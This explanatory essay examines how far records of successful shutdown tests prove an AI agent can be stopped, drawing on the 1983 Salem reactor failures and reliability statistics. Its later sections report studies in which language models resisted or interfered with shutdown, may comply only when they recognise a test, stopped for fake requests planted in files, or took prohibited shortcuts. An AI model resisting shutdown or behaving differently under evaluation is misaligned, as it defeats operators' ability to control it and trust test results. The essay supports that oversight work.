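Part of this could be sampling error. Suppose the outcome occurs on 75% of days whether or not someone acts, and they act on 95 days out of 100. That leaves five days for comparison, and there is about a 10% chance that the outcome occurs on two or fewer of them, which would make a useless action look quite effective. But Blanco and colleagues found that how often people acted predicted their judgements better than the contingency they had experienced. The bias also persisted as people gained experience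 over the trials.

### Salem, February 1983

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, a human stepped in so quickly that nobody noticed an automatic shutdown had failed.

The power that held up the control rods of Salem's first reactor ran through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop into the core and stop the reaction. Each breaker had two devices that could open it, an undervoltage attachment and a shunt trip. The automatic protection system triggered only the undervoltage attachment, while an operator who turned the manual handle triggered both devices.

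On 22 February, during a start-up at 20% power, the water level in a steam generator fell and the protection system sent a valid shutdown signal, but both breakers stayed closed. About three seconds later, an operator shut the reactor down by hand. According to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigators then concentrated on why the operator had tripped the reactor, and missed the failure of both breakers. The company's account, in NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983), gives the same sequence.

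Three days later the plant was starting up again, at 12% power, when both breakers failed in the same way. This time the operators took about 25 seconds to shut the reactor down. The NRC sent a team, whose questions led the company to look again at the computer printout from 22 February. The company did not realise until 26 February that the breakers had failed on the 22nd too, according to NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983).

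The manual trip did help to hide the first failure for four days, but it was only part of the reason. When the supervisor ordered the trip, the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back before he could use it. The automatic signal came within seconds of the manual trip, and the NRC thought this timing may have kept him from noticing that the automatic system had failed. The printout had recorded the failure, but the company had no formal procedure for reviewing a shutdown, and its officials blamed an inadequate investigation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A-panel reports on failure at plant in New Jersey* (1983). The engineer with the nightly restarts is worse off, because even a better investigation would find nothing in her log.

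Salem's operator had some warning. According to the NRC, a breaker at the plant's second reactor failed a test in August 1982, and one there failed to open when needed on 6 January 1983. The company blamed the January failure on dirt and corrosion in the undervoltage attachment. It then had the attachments on the first reactor's breakers cleaned and lubricated, though not as the manufacturer's latest instructions recommended. Both of those breakers worked on 20 February but failed two days later. The company opened the breakers every week, but with the shunt trip, which the automatic system didn't use. It tested each undervoltage attachment only once every two months, and the NRC judged the periodic tests ineffective at detecting this kind of failure. The most probable cause was wear from frequent use of the attachment, made worse by poor maintenance and lack of lubrication. Shortly after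 the failure on 25 February, someone lubricated all but one of the failed attachments. This routine care removed the fault that the investigators wanted to study, and nobody could make those attachments fail again.

Nobody was hurt, and both February failures happened at low power. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at about 0.23% for each event, given the failed breakers. It assumed that operators fail to shut a reactor down by hand about one time in ten. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes the case as the first in which a US commercial nuclear plant failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

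The same thing could happen on a small scale at the retailer. An employee who presses "cancel" and then empties the refund queue out of habit will see the refunds stop every time, and she may come to believe that "cancel" alone stops them. A night-shift colleague who has only seen her press the button won't know to empty the queue.

### Skills that go unused

The employee at the retailer at least gets some practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that people lose physical skills they don't use and find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. An operator who was once expert at running a process by hand may become a beginner again after years of watching a machine run it. Bainbridge added that people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. She also described how the thermostat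 problem affects operators. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault until it is too large to control, so the operator sees no trend beforehand.

The handle that came off at Salem fits her account, since the NRC attributed it to the operator's unfamiliarity with the switch. On 25 February, the operators on shift took about thirty minutes to realise that the automatic system had failed. The company then trained its staff on a revised seven-step procedure for shutting the reactor down by hand. NRC staff checked five test papers at random, and only one trainee had listed all seven steps correctly. The trainees had also had no chance to practise them.

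Looking after a system gives its operator practice in some skills but not others. The retailer's engineer could restart the agent with little thought, but she may never have revoked its payment credentials, stopped its helper agents or set the number of copies to zero. Because she was so good at restarting it, she and her manager could easily think she was ready for those tasks too.

### The cost of stopping

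Looking after a system well also makes people depend on it. As the agent becomes more reliable, the retailer moves more work to it, lets experienced staff go and promises customers faster replies. The off switch still works the same way, and a complete shutdown might take ten minutes in the third year, as it did in the first, but the retailer would be much less willing to order one.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose stopping the agent costs *C*, letting it run when it is faulty costs *H*, and the operator thinks it is faulty with probability *p*. If stopping prevents all of the harm, the operator should stop the agent when *pH* is greater than *C*, or

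*p* > *C*/*H*.

Let *H* be $1 million. In the first year, staff can take over by hand and a stop costs $5,000, so stopping makes sense if the operator thinks the chance of a fault is above 0.5%. By the third year, there is nobody to take over and a stop costs $200,000, which raises the threshold to 20%. An alarm that leads the operator to suspect a 5% chance of a fault would therefore justify a stop in the first year but not in the third. An operator who remembers how readily the company stopped the agent in the first year will overestimate how readily it would do so now.

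Part of the difficulty of shutting a system down may be emotional. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that people's attachment to AI systems, and misplaced concern for the systems' welfare, will produce perhaps as much opposition to unplugging them as economic dependence does. The paper suggests avoiding dependence on unproven systems or planning ways to reduce the harm of a necessary shutdown.

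Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, worries that people may be tempted to keep collecting an AI system's benefits when they ought to tell it to shut down. His unusual proposal is to give an advanced AI system the goal of being shut down, inside a sandbox that it can escape only if it has become dangerously capable. Escaping would give it access to a shutdown button. He writes that this might go wrong if the system goes years without escaping, people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and it then works out how to shut itself down. The shutdown would work as intended but cause harm because people depended on the system. He adds that they might go back to an older system if the harm isn't too immediate.

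### Evidence about AI operators

The restart calculation and the feedback equations apply to any system that meets their assumptions, including an AI agent. There is also direct evidence that agent software can hide what happens without an operator's help. In Khan's tests, a new worker process picked up a job after the old one had shut down, so someone who routinely starts new workers would not notice that the job had outlived the old one.

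The claim that AI operators become overconfident is an inference from other settings, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that an engineer who tends an agent will overrate how much it needs her. This is plausible given the button experiments, though she has far more technical knowledge than the students had and can look at how the agent works. The second is that believing the agent needs her will make her overrate her ability to stop it. Alloy and Abramson, and Blanco and colleagues, didn't test this. They measured how much control people thought they had over an outcome, and didn't ask anyone to stop a system that might continue. After a year of tending an agent, some engineers might even become less sure that they could stop it, having seen how many odd things can keep a process running.

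Bainbridge wrote about industrial automation, and Salem was a nuclear plant with strict rules and licensed operators. A retailer seems unlikely to practise its rarely used controls more than a nuclear plant did, but nobody can estimate the size of the effect for AI agents from either source. The dependence argument is based on ordinary economics, and Conitzer's scenario is a thought experiment about systems more advanced than the retailer's.

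### What tending does teach

An operator who looks after a system also learns things that an outsider would miss. The person who pays the bills knows which companies host parts of it, and the person who renews the credentials knows which ones exist and what breaks when one expires. This is a good part of the record that Lu wants an operator to have before a shutdown. Someone who has watched many crashes will also have a better idea of where to look for a restart rule than an auditor working from a diagram.

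Tending is rarely perfect. People fall ill, scripts fail and suppliers have outages. Each lapse, like the expired password, is a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes what the operator does but that nobody planned as a test. An operator who records these lapses and what the system did during them can learn a lot without having to stage a test.

The reason for a missed restart matters, though, as it did with the stops planned for quiet Sunday mornings. If the engineer skips the restart only when the agent looks healthy, her notes will overstate how well it copes without one. A restart missed because a password expired is better evidence than one she chose to skip, because the expiry doesn't depend on the agent's condition.

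She can also create the variation herself. Control engineers sometimes get better results with the controller running than without it, according to *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification*, because the tests can be shorter and the plant behaves more simply. The engineer could likewise keep tending the agent but let a random number choose one night in twenty on which to skip the restart, with someone on hand in case the agent fails. That would give her about 18 nights a year to compare with the rest. To learn about stopping, she could leave a longer gap between the stop and the start. Ten minutes on a quiet night would be enough for something like Firm B's waiting program to bring the agent back while she watched.

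## How much does a record of successful shutdown tests prove?

Suppose the retailer's engineer now tests complete shutdowns. Each time, she cancels the agent's run, withdraws its credentials, sets the number of copies to zero and waits. A colleague then searches the payment queue and the cloud accounts for anything still active, and the test counts as a success only if he finds nothing. After 100 tests, all successful, her manager asks how likely the next shutdown is to fail.

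### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the probability that a shutdown fails. If *p* is the same in every test and the tests don't affect each other, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, the chance of 100 successes in a row is about 1 in 38,000, so the engineer can dismiss a failure rate that high. If *p* is 1%, the chance is 37%, so her record is quite compatible with a 1% failure rate.

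By convention, statisticians often draw the line where the record would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 100 successes it is 2.95%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the engineer would have had less than a 5% chance of getting her clean record.

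According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean tests to put the limit below 10%, 299 to put it below 1% and 2,995 to put it below 1 in 1,000. If each test took the retailer's agent offline for an hour, 2,995 tests would mean about 125 days without customer service. A single failure would raise the requirement from 2,995 to about 4,740 tests, even if the engineer changed nothing afterwards.

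*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean record should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful output, the odds shift towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of almost 14. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones.

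As an alternative to running more tests, Kaur considers a test that a bad system fails 90% of the time and a good system fails 10% of the time. Passing it once shifts the odds toward the system being good by a factor of 9. The same shift would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 0.1% case. The engineer could probably learn more by filling the refund queue before one shutdown than by running many more tests on quiet nights.

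### Adding a prior belief

The manager needs a prior to calculate how likely the next shutdown is to fail, because the upper limit alone doesn't determine it. A prior is a statement of how plausible each value of *p* was before the tests. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *n* successes, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a distribution proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of that distribution, 1/(*n* + 2), is the probability that the next test fails.

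| Successes, no failures | 95% upper limit on *p* | Chance that the next test fails (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.98% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.033% |

So the engineer could answer "about 1%". But with the same prior, the chance that her next 100 tests all succeed is 101/201, just over half.

A uniform prior is a strange starting point for someone who knows the system, because it gives the first shutdown a 50% chance of failing. Suppose the operator had instead thought there was a 50% chance that the shutdown procedure had no faults, and used the uniform prior for the other 50%. After 100 successes, the chance that the next test fails would be 1/102², or about 1 in 10,000. This is about a hundred times lower than the uniform prior alone gives after the same tests, and the difference comes entirely from what she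 believed at the start.

Conservative Bayesian inference is one response to this problem. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend, and the method uses whichever compatible prior is least favourable to her claim. Suppose the engineer can defend only the 50% chance of no faults, and wants to claim that *p* is at most 1%. The least favourable prior puts the other 50% just above 1%, where a bad procedure is hardest to tell from a good one. Her confidence in the claim after *n* successes is then

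0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ),

which is 73% after 100 tests and 95% after 299.

A single failure would invalidate this argument. It would prove that the procedure has a fault, and all the remaining probability would lie above 1%, however many successes followed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds more generally that, for some prior beliefs, no amount of failure-free operation after a failure is enough to support the claim.

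### When one in a thousand isn't enough

Aircraft designers need far more than 99.9% reliability from some of their software. In 1993, two papers argued that nobody could show such reliability by testing.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so a test of one copy would take an expected 1.14 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. Extrapolating from one experimental program, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one would take about 340,000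 years to find.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of lasting another *t* hours. To have 50% confidence in a billion more hours, they would need to have seen it run for a billion hours without failing. A strong prior belief could replace most of that testing, but that belief would need its own evidence. A good record with the same development method provides little, because after *n* successful projects the chance that the next one succeeds is only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

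Off switches are easier to test than flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculated what would happen if a program received one input a month instead of ten a second, and each test took a tenth of a second. The expected testing time fell from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They set this result aside because they were studying real-time control, but people rarely use an off switch, so it is more like the slow program. If the retailer can accept one failure in 1,000 shutdowns and can test a copy of its agent automatically in a minute, 2,995 tests take about two days. The retailer then has to establish whether the copy behaves like the live system.

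Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted when they returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. As a result, more of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the "oracle", the check that decides whether each result is correct. If the engineer's colleague had looked at nothing but the control panel, 2,995 successes would show only that the panel reliably displays "cancelled".

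Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who cited them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had claimed only that each kind of evidence can support reliability claims up to some limit, which depends on the system. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

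*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability that a tester will meet a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. It checks the bound by drawing samples from 4,961 sessions whose failures are already known. The bound uses the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once. A simpler estimate divides that number by the number of tests. If 100 shutdown tests had exposed three kinds of leftover activity, once each, this estimate would put the chance of the next test exposing a fourth kind at about 3%.

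### A switch that can break while it waits

All these calculations treat *p* as fixed, but an off switch can work in January and be broken by June without anyone noticing. Engineers who maintain emergency valves and reactor shutdown systems have a standard way of dealing with this. In their terms, a demand is an occasion when someone needs the device, a hidden failure is a fault that shows only during a test or a demand, and a proof test is a periodic test for finding hidden failures.

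Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and a proof test every τ hours finds and repairs them all. Just after a test, the probability that the device is broken is zero. After *t* hours it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* while λ*t* is small. It therefore climbs in nearly a straight line to λτ just before the next test, and its average over the interval is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2.

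If a device has one hidden failure per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the average probability that it fails when needed is 0.0044, or about 1 in 230. The device is also broken without anyone knowing for that share of the time, an average of 38 hours a year. In most years the actual time is zero, and occasionally it is many months.

A long clean record is normal for such a device. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand find that a component with twice that failure rate passes about 56 yearly tests, on average, before failing one. Over those decades, it would still fail about once in every 114 times it was needed.

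The timing of the latest test therefore matters as well as the number of tests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses the rule of thumb that the demand rate (how often an emergency requires a shutdown) multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1. Otherwise an emergency may well occur after a fault develops but before a test detects it.

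Software doesn't wear out like a valve, because its faults are there from the beginning, as Butler and Finelli point out. But the systems around an AI agent keep changing. A password expires, a colleague adds a restart rule, or the payment company changes how it queues refunds. If changes like these disabled the retailer's shutdown procedure once every two years on average, the procedure would be broken about 21% of the time with a yearly proof test and about 2% of the time with a monthly one.

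### Faults the test can't find

The formula λτ/2 assumes a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that this means the test conditions match a real demand, the test reveals every hidden failure without causing new ones, and repairs leave the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough.

To relax the second one, let *C* be the test's coverage, the share of hidden failures it can find. The rest stay hidden until a demand or a complete overhaul, which happens every *T* hours. The average probability of failure on demand becomes

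*C*λτ/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*T*/2.

If the yearly test on the same device finds only 80% of faults and the overhaul comes after ten years, the two terms are 0.0035 and 0.0088, for a total of about 0.012. This is nearly three times the 0.0044 for a perfect test, although the device fails no more often and the engineers test it on the same days. The total is higher because the fifth of faults that the test misses can accumulate for ten years, and these faults account for about 71% of it.

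The change also lowers the device's safety integrity level, the grade industrial standards give a safety function, from 2 to 1. According to Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), level 2 covers average probabilities of failure on demand from 0.001 to 0.01, and level 1 covers 0.01 to 0.1.

Testing more often does little about faults that the test can't detect. Monthly tests with 80% coverage would lower the average only to 0.0091, while keeping the yearly schedule but raising coverage to 95% would lower it to 0.0064. HSE gives a similar example of a valve that gets a full test every four years. Adding a partial test every three months cuts its average from 0.032 to 0.015. But even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 0.014, because the remaining faults are in parts that the partial test doesn't check.

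The weekly breaker tests at Salem missed the faulty undervoltage attachments for this reason. Testing the retailer's shutdown by pressing "cancel" every day would have the same flaw, because it would test the button but not the payment queue.

A test can be incomplete for good reasons. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* mentions components that a test would destroy, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, and others that staff can't test while the plant is running or without putting themselves in danger. The retailer can't test the withdrawal of its live payment credentials without interrupting real refunds. It could leave that step out of the monthly test, but then it would have to treat faults in that step as ones the test can't detect.

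### Two off switches

Two off switches that each fail 1% of the time would both fail only 1 time in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

But some causes can disable both switches. The retailer's "cancel" button and its page for withdrawing credentials might use the same login service, so an outage there would take out both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model, which Lundteigen and Rausand describe, assumes that a fixed share of each switch's failures have a common cause and that the rest are independent. With a 5% share, the chance that both switches fail is

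(0.95 × 0.01)² + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00009 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.0006.

This is about six times the independent figure, and roughly 85% of it comes from the common causes. The two breakers at Salem, which had the same poor maintenance, failed together both times.

Testing the switches separately can't show that their failures are independent. To support the 1 in 10,000 figure, an operator would have to test them together about 30,000 times without a double failure. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions of a program, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If double failures occur once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see one. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently, and overestimate the average time between double failures by a factor of more than 300.

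In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are hard for any version, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Something similar could happen during a real shutdown if an overloaded cloud service slowed down every control that an employee tried.

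When there is no evidence about how two failures are related, *R-BED* uses only the limits that probability theory guarantees. If two switches each fail 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 1%, and at 1% the second switch adds no protection.

### When earlier tests stop counting

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that the system hasn't changed, that the tests took place under the same conditions as real demands, and that the trials were independent. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

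A model update changes the system, as a repair changes a program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and that programmers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose developer replaces the language model every month. If the engineer runs 100 clean tests on each of twelve versions, she can't combine them into 1,200 tests and claim an upper limit of 0.25%. The current version has only its own 100 tests, so its limit is about 3%.

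After an update, however, earlier tests of enforceability tend to remain more informative than tests of compliance. A new language model may respond differently to an instruction to stop, but the cloud service will still respond as before when an employee sets the number of running copies to zero.

A new tool can make an agent harder to shut down even if the agent is as obedient as ever. Suppose the retailer lets its agent schedule jobs on the courier company's platform. The agent's activity can now continue there, and none of the earlier shutdowns covered that platform. If such jobs are waiting during 10% of real shutdown demands, 2,995 earlier successes limit the failure rate to 0.1% only for the other 90%. The tests don't rule out shutdown failing every time a job is waiting, so the overall limit is 0.9 × 0.1% + 10%, or about 10.1%. Littlewood and Strigini point out more generally that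 a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

Independence can fail even with a simple agent. If the engineer runs her 100 tests in ten batches, and everything in a batch succeeds or fails together because the queue is in the same state, she effectively has ten tests, and her upper limit rises from 3% to 26%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian methods to tests whose results may be related.

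An adaptive agent is harder to test because its behaviour may depend on earlier tests or on signs that it is being tested. It might keep notes between runs and treat a stop command at the usual time as routine. Kaur argues that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it recognises a test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

An agent that obeys only when it recognises a test would pass as many tests as one that always obeys, so the engineer couldn't tell from even 3,000 successes which kind she has. To find out, she would need a test that the agent can't distinguish from a real demand. Or she could rely on an off switch that works whether or not the agent obeys, and test that instead.

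## What do shutdown tests on AI models measure?

The retailer's engineer tests a complete shutdown, including the payment queue and the cloud accounts. Published tests on AI models are usually narrower. Researchers give a language model a task. Partway through, they tell it to stop or warn it that it is about to be shut down, and they record what it does next. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in such tests. The conclusions an operator can draw from this result, or from a test in which every model complied, depend heavily on the instructions and the scoring.

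### One test, four sets of instructions

In the best-known test, which Palisade Research designed, a model solves maths problems that it requests one at a time, and it must submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it receives a notice that its next request will shut the machine down. To comply, it has to make that request anyway and lose the chance to submit its answers.

In 2025 an interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, ran a version of this test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the results as Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The team ran 1,000 episodes with each set of instructions:

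| Instructions to the model | Episodes with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may arrive, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 samples under the last two sets of instructions.

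The team read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before acting. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish the task, or at least keep its answers. The user had given it two conflicting instructions without saying which took priority. Google DeepMind calls this instruction ambiguity and considers it a simpler explanation than a survival drive. In a further experiment, the shutdown notice arrived only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time.

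The clarified instructions also told Gemini to keep requesting problems. The team added this because the model sometimes requested none, apparently in an attempt to accept the shutdown. Clearer instructions on *how* to comply may therefore explain part of the rise from 84% to 100%.

By the zero-failure bound, a model that succeeds in all 1,000 of 1,000 runs could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and one that succeeds in 500 of 500 could have a rate of up to 0.6%. These limits hold only for the model, task and wording tested. When the instructions gave no advance warning, the same model failed 93% of the time. A few sentences of instructions made that difference, and more runs with the original wording would not have revealed it.

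Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording works in general. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them. In a one-week replication that BlueDot published, o4-mini interfered with the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs when the instructions only asked it to allow a shutdown, and in none of 100 runs when the wording was based on DeepMind's.

An operator can easily recreate the conflict without noticing. If the retailer has instructed the agent never to leave a customer's case unfinished, a message telling it to stop halfway through one puts it in much the same position as Gemini with its unsubmitted answers.

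### What counts as complying

DeepMind's team counted any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance. A model would fail if it looked at some files before complying, tried to submit its answers early, or stopped responding. Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown.

The two rules give very different figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without an advance warning, non-compliance is 93% under the strict rule, while Palisade counted 9 cases in 100 runs, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 model defied shutdown commands in autonomy test*. With an instruction to allow the shutdown, it is 16% under the strict rule, while *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that Gemini complied in every test. The scoring may not explain the whole difference, because DeepMind's team had to reconstruct the test from published transcripts.

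Both rules are valid. If every extra action might send out another refund, the retailer needs to know how often the agent does anything after a stop request. Someone who wants to know whether models resist shutdown would learn little from the strict figure, because it includes models that were only trying to save their work.

### When the model suspects a test

In non-compliant episodes, Gemini's reasoning often included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. This speculation appeared in 33% of the episodes without an advance warning and 89% of those with one, based on a language model's classifications, a sample of which people checked.

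The higher percentage applies to far fewer episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, the warning reduced the non-compliant ones in which Gemini voiced this suspicion from about 307 to 142, and those in which it didn't from about 623 to 18. The warning therefore removed nearly all the failures without the suspicion, but only about half of those with it. These figures exclude the episodes in which Gemini complied, so they can't show whether the suspicion made it less likely to comply.

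In the online discussion of the study, a co-author compared the test to an escape room where a player finds the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. The player may well conclude that the puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game. A model that reasons like this could fail the test and still stop when a real operator asks it to.

Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its test runs and always complies in those, but fails to comply in a share *x* of the others. Its overall failure rate is (1 − *r*)*x*. After 1,000 clean runs this is at most 0.3%, so

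*x* ≤ 0.3% / (1 − *r*).

*x* could be as high as 3% if the model recognises 90% of the runs as tests, and as high as 30% if it recognises 99%. The operator mainly needs to know *x* because shutdown has to work in a real emergency.

Newer models often mention being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that checks models for deception, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but did not consider them substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had only a few days for testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment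 assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Such percentages are only a lower bound on actual recognition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and that outside researchers often see only part of its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in each of six models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model acts on it.

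Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers inserted remarks about being tested into the models' reasoning, or removed them, and the answers changed little or not at all. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes an Anthropic experiment that adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally so that it said less often that it was being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. Runs in which a model mentions a test may therefore still be informative, but nobody knows how much to discount them.

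A failed test may still point to a real risk, even if the model thought the situation was artificial. The UK AI Security Institute, which also tested Astra, noted that in past security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits. A model that ignores a shutdown notice because it seems fake might also ignore a real one that it mistakes for fake.

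### Tests on 2026 models

Later researchers have tried to make the tests more varied and less recognisable. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request and recorded the next response. It used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks and 50 recorded conversations with software developers. Six wordings of the request, ten cut-off points and seven models brought the total to 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator.

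Across the seven models, the non-compliance rate averaged 0.8% on the first benchmark, 3.6% on the second and 1.4% on the developer conversations. Rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9% of the time on the first benchmark and 11.7% on the second, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

Four models had no failures in 3,000 requests each on the developer conversations. If those requests were independent, the upper limit on each model's failure rate would be 0.1%. But the requests came from only 50 conversations, and if all requests from the same conversation succeed or fail together, the limit is 5.8%.

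Ambiguity and scoring also affect these results. One request included a notice that the agent had used 95% of its budget of tokens, the units of text it processes, and an order to terminate immediately. Kimi K3 responded to such a request by writing that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses with a classified reason on the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing a shutdown. These may be closer to form-filling errors than to resistance. Doubt about who sent the request can't explain all the failures, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on those conversations came after the signature check had confirmed the sender.

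Without the signature check, Fable 5's non-compliance on the second benchmark rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none. A high compliance score may therefore mean that an agent will stop for anyone, which would let a stranger shut down the retailer's customer service.

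To see how artificial the tests looked, the researchers had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The developer conversations scored 0.43 on average before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it. Transcripts of real use scored 0.81, while the two benchmarks scored 0.95 and 0.98. The developer conversations looked no more artificial than real use, which is encouraging. But the sharp rise suggests that a shutdown request can itself be a sign of a test, and the models under test might have detected clues that the two judges did not.

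OpenAI reports a related test of its "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Partway through a task, the situation changed. For example, the user might withdraw permission for an action. The agents responded properly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the permission explicitly changed. Seventeen successes in 17 episodes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%. OpenAI also warns in the system card that finding no failures in its tests of restrictions doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

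In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour, including resistance to shutdown. They gave ten models realistic office and computing tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two models accounted for about two-thirds of these, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85%. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not succeed, but telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. An agent with no permitted way to finish its job is therefore a greater concern for an operator than one told that its job is critical.

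In systems of several agents, a model may also interfere with another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports that a September 2026 study of 17 models found such interference in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These controlled experiments don't show that models would resist a real shutdown.

### From test results to catastrophe

Some people take shutdown tests as evidence of a much larger danger. Thorstad divides their argument into three claims: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations; without substantial intervention, some future systems probably will too; and some of those will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He expects few critics to dispute the first two claims but finds too little evidence for the third.

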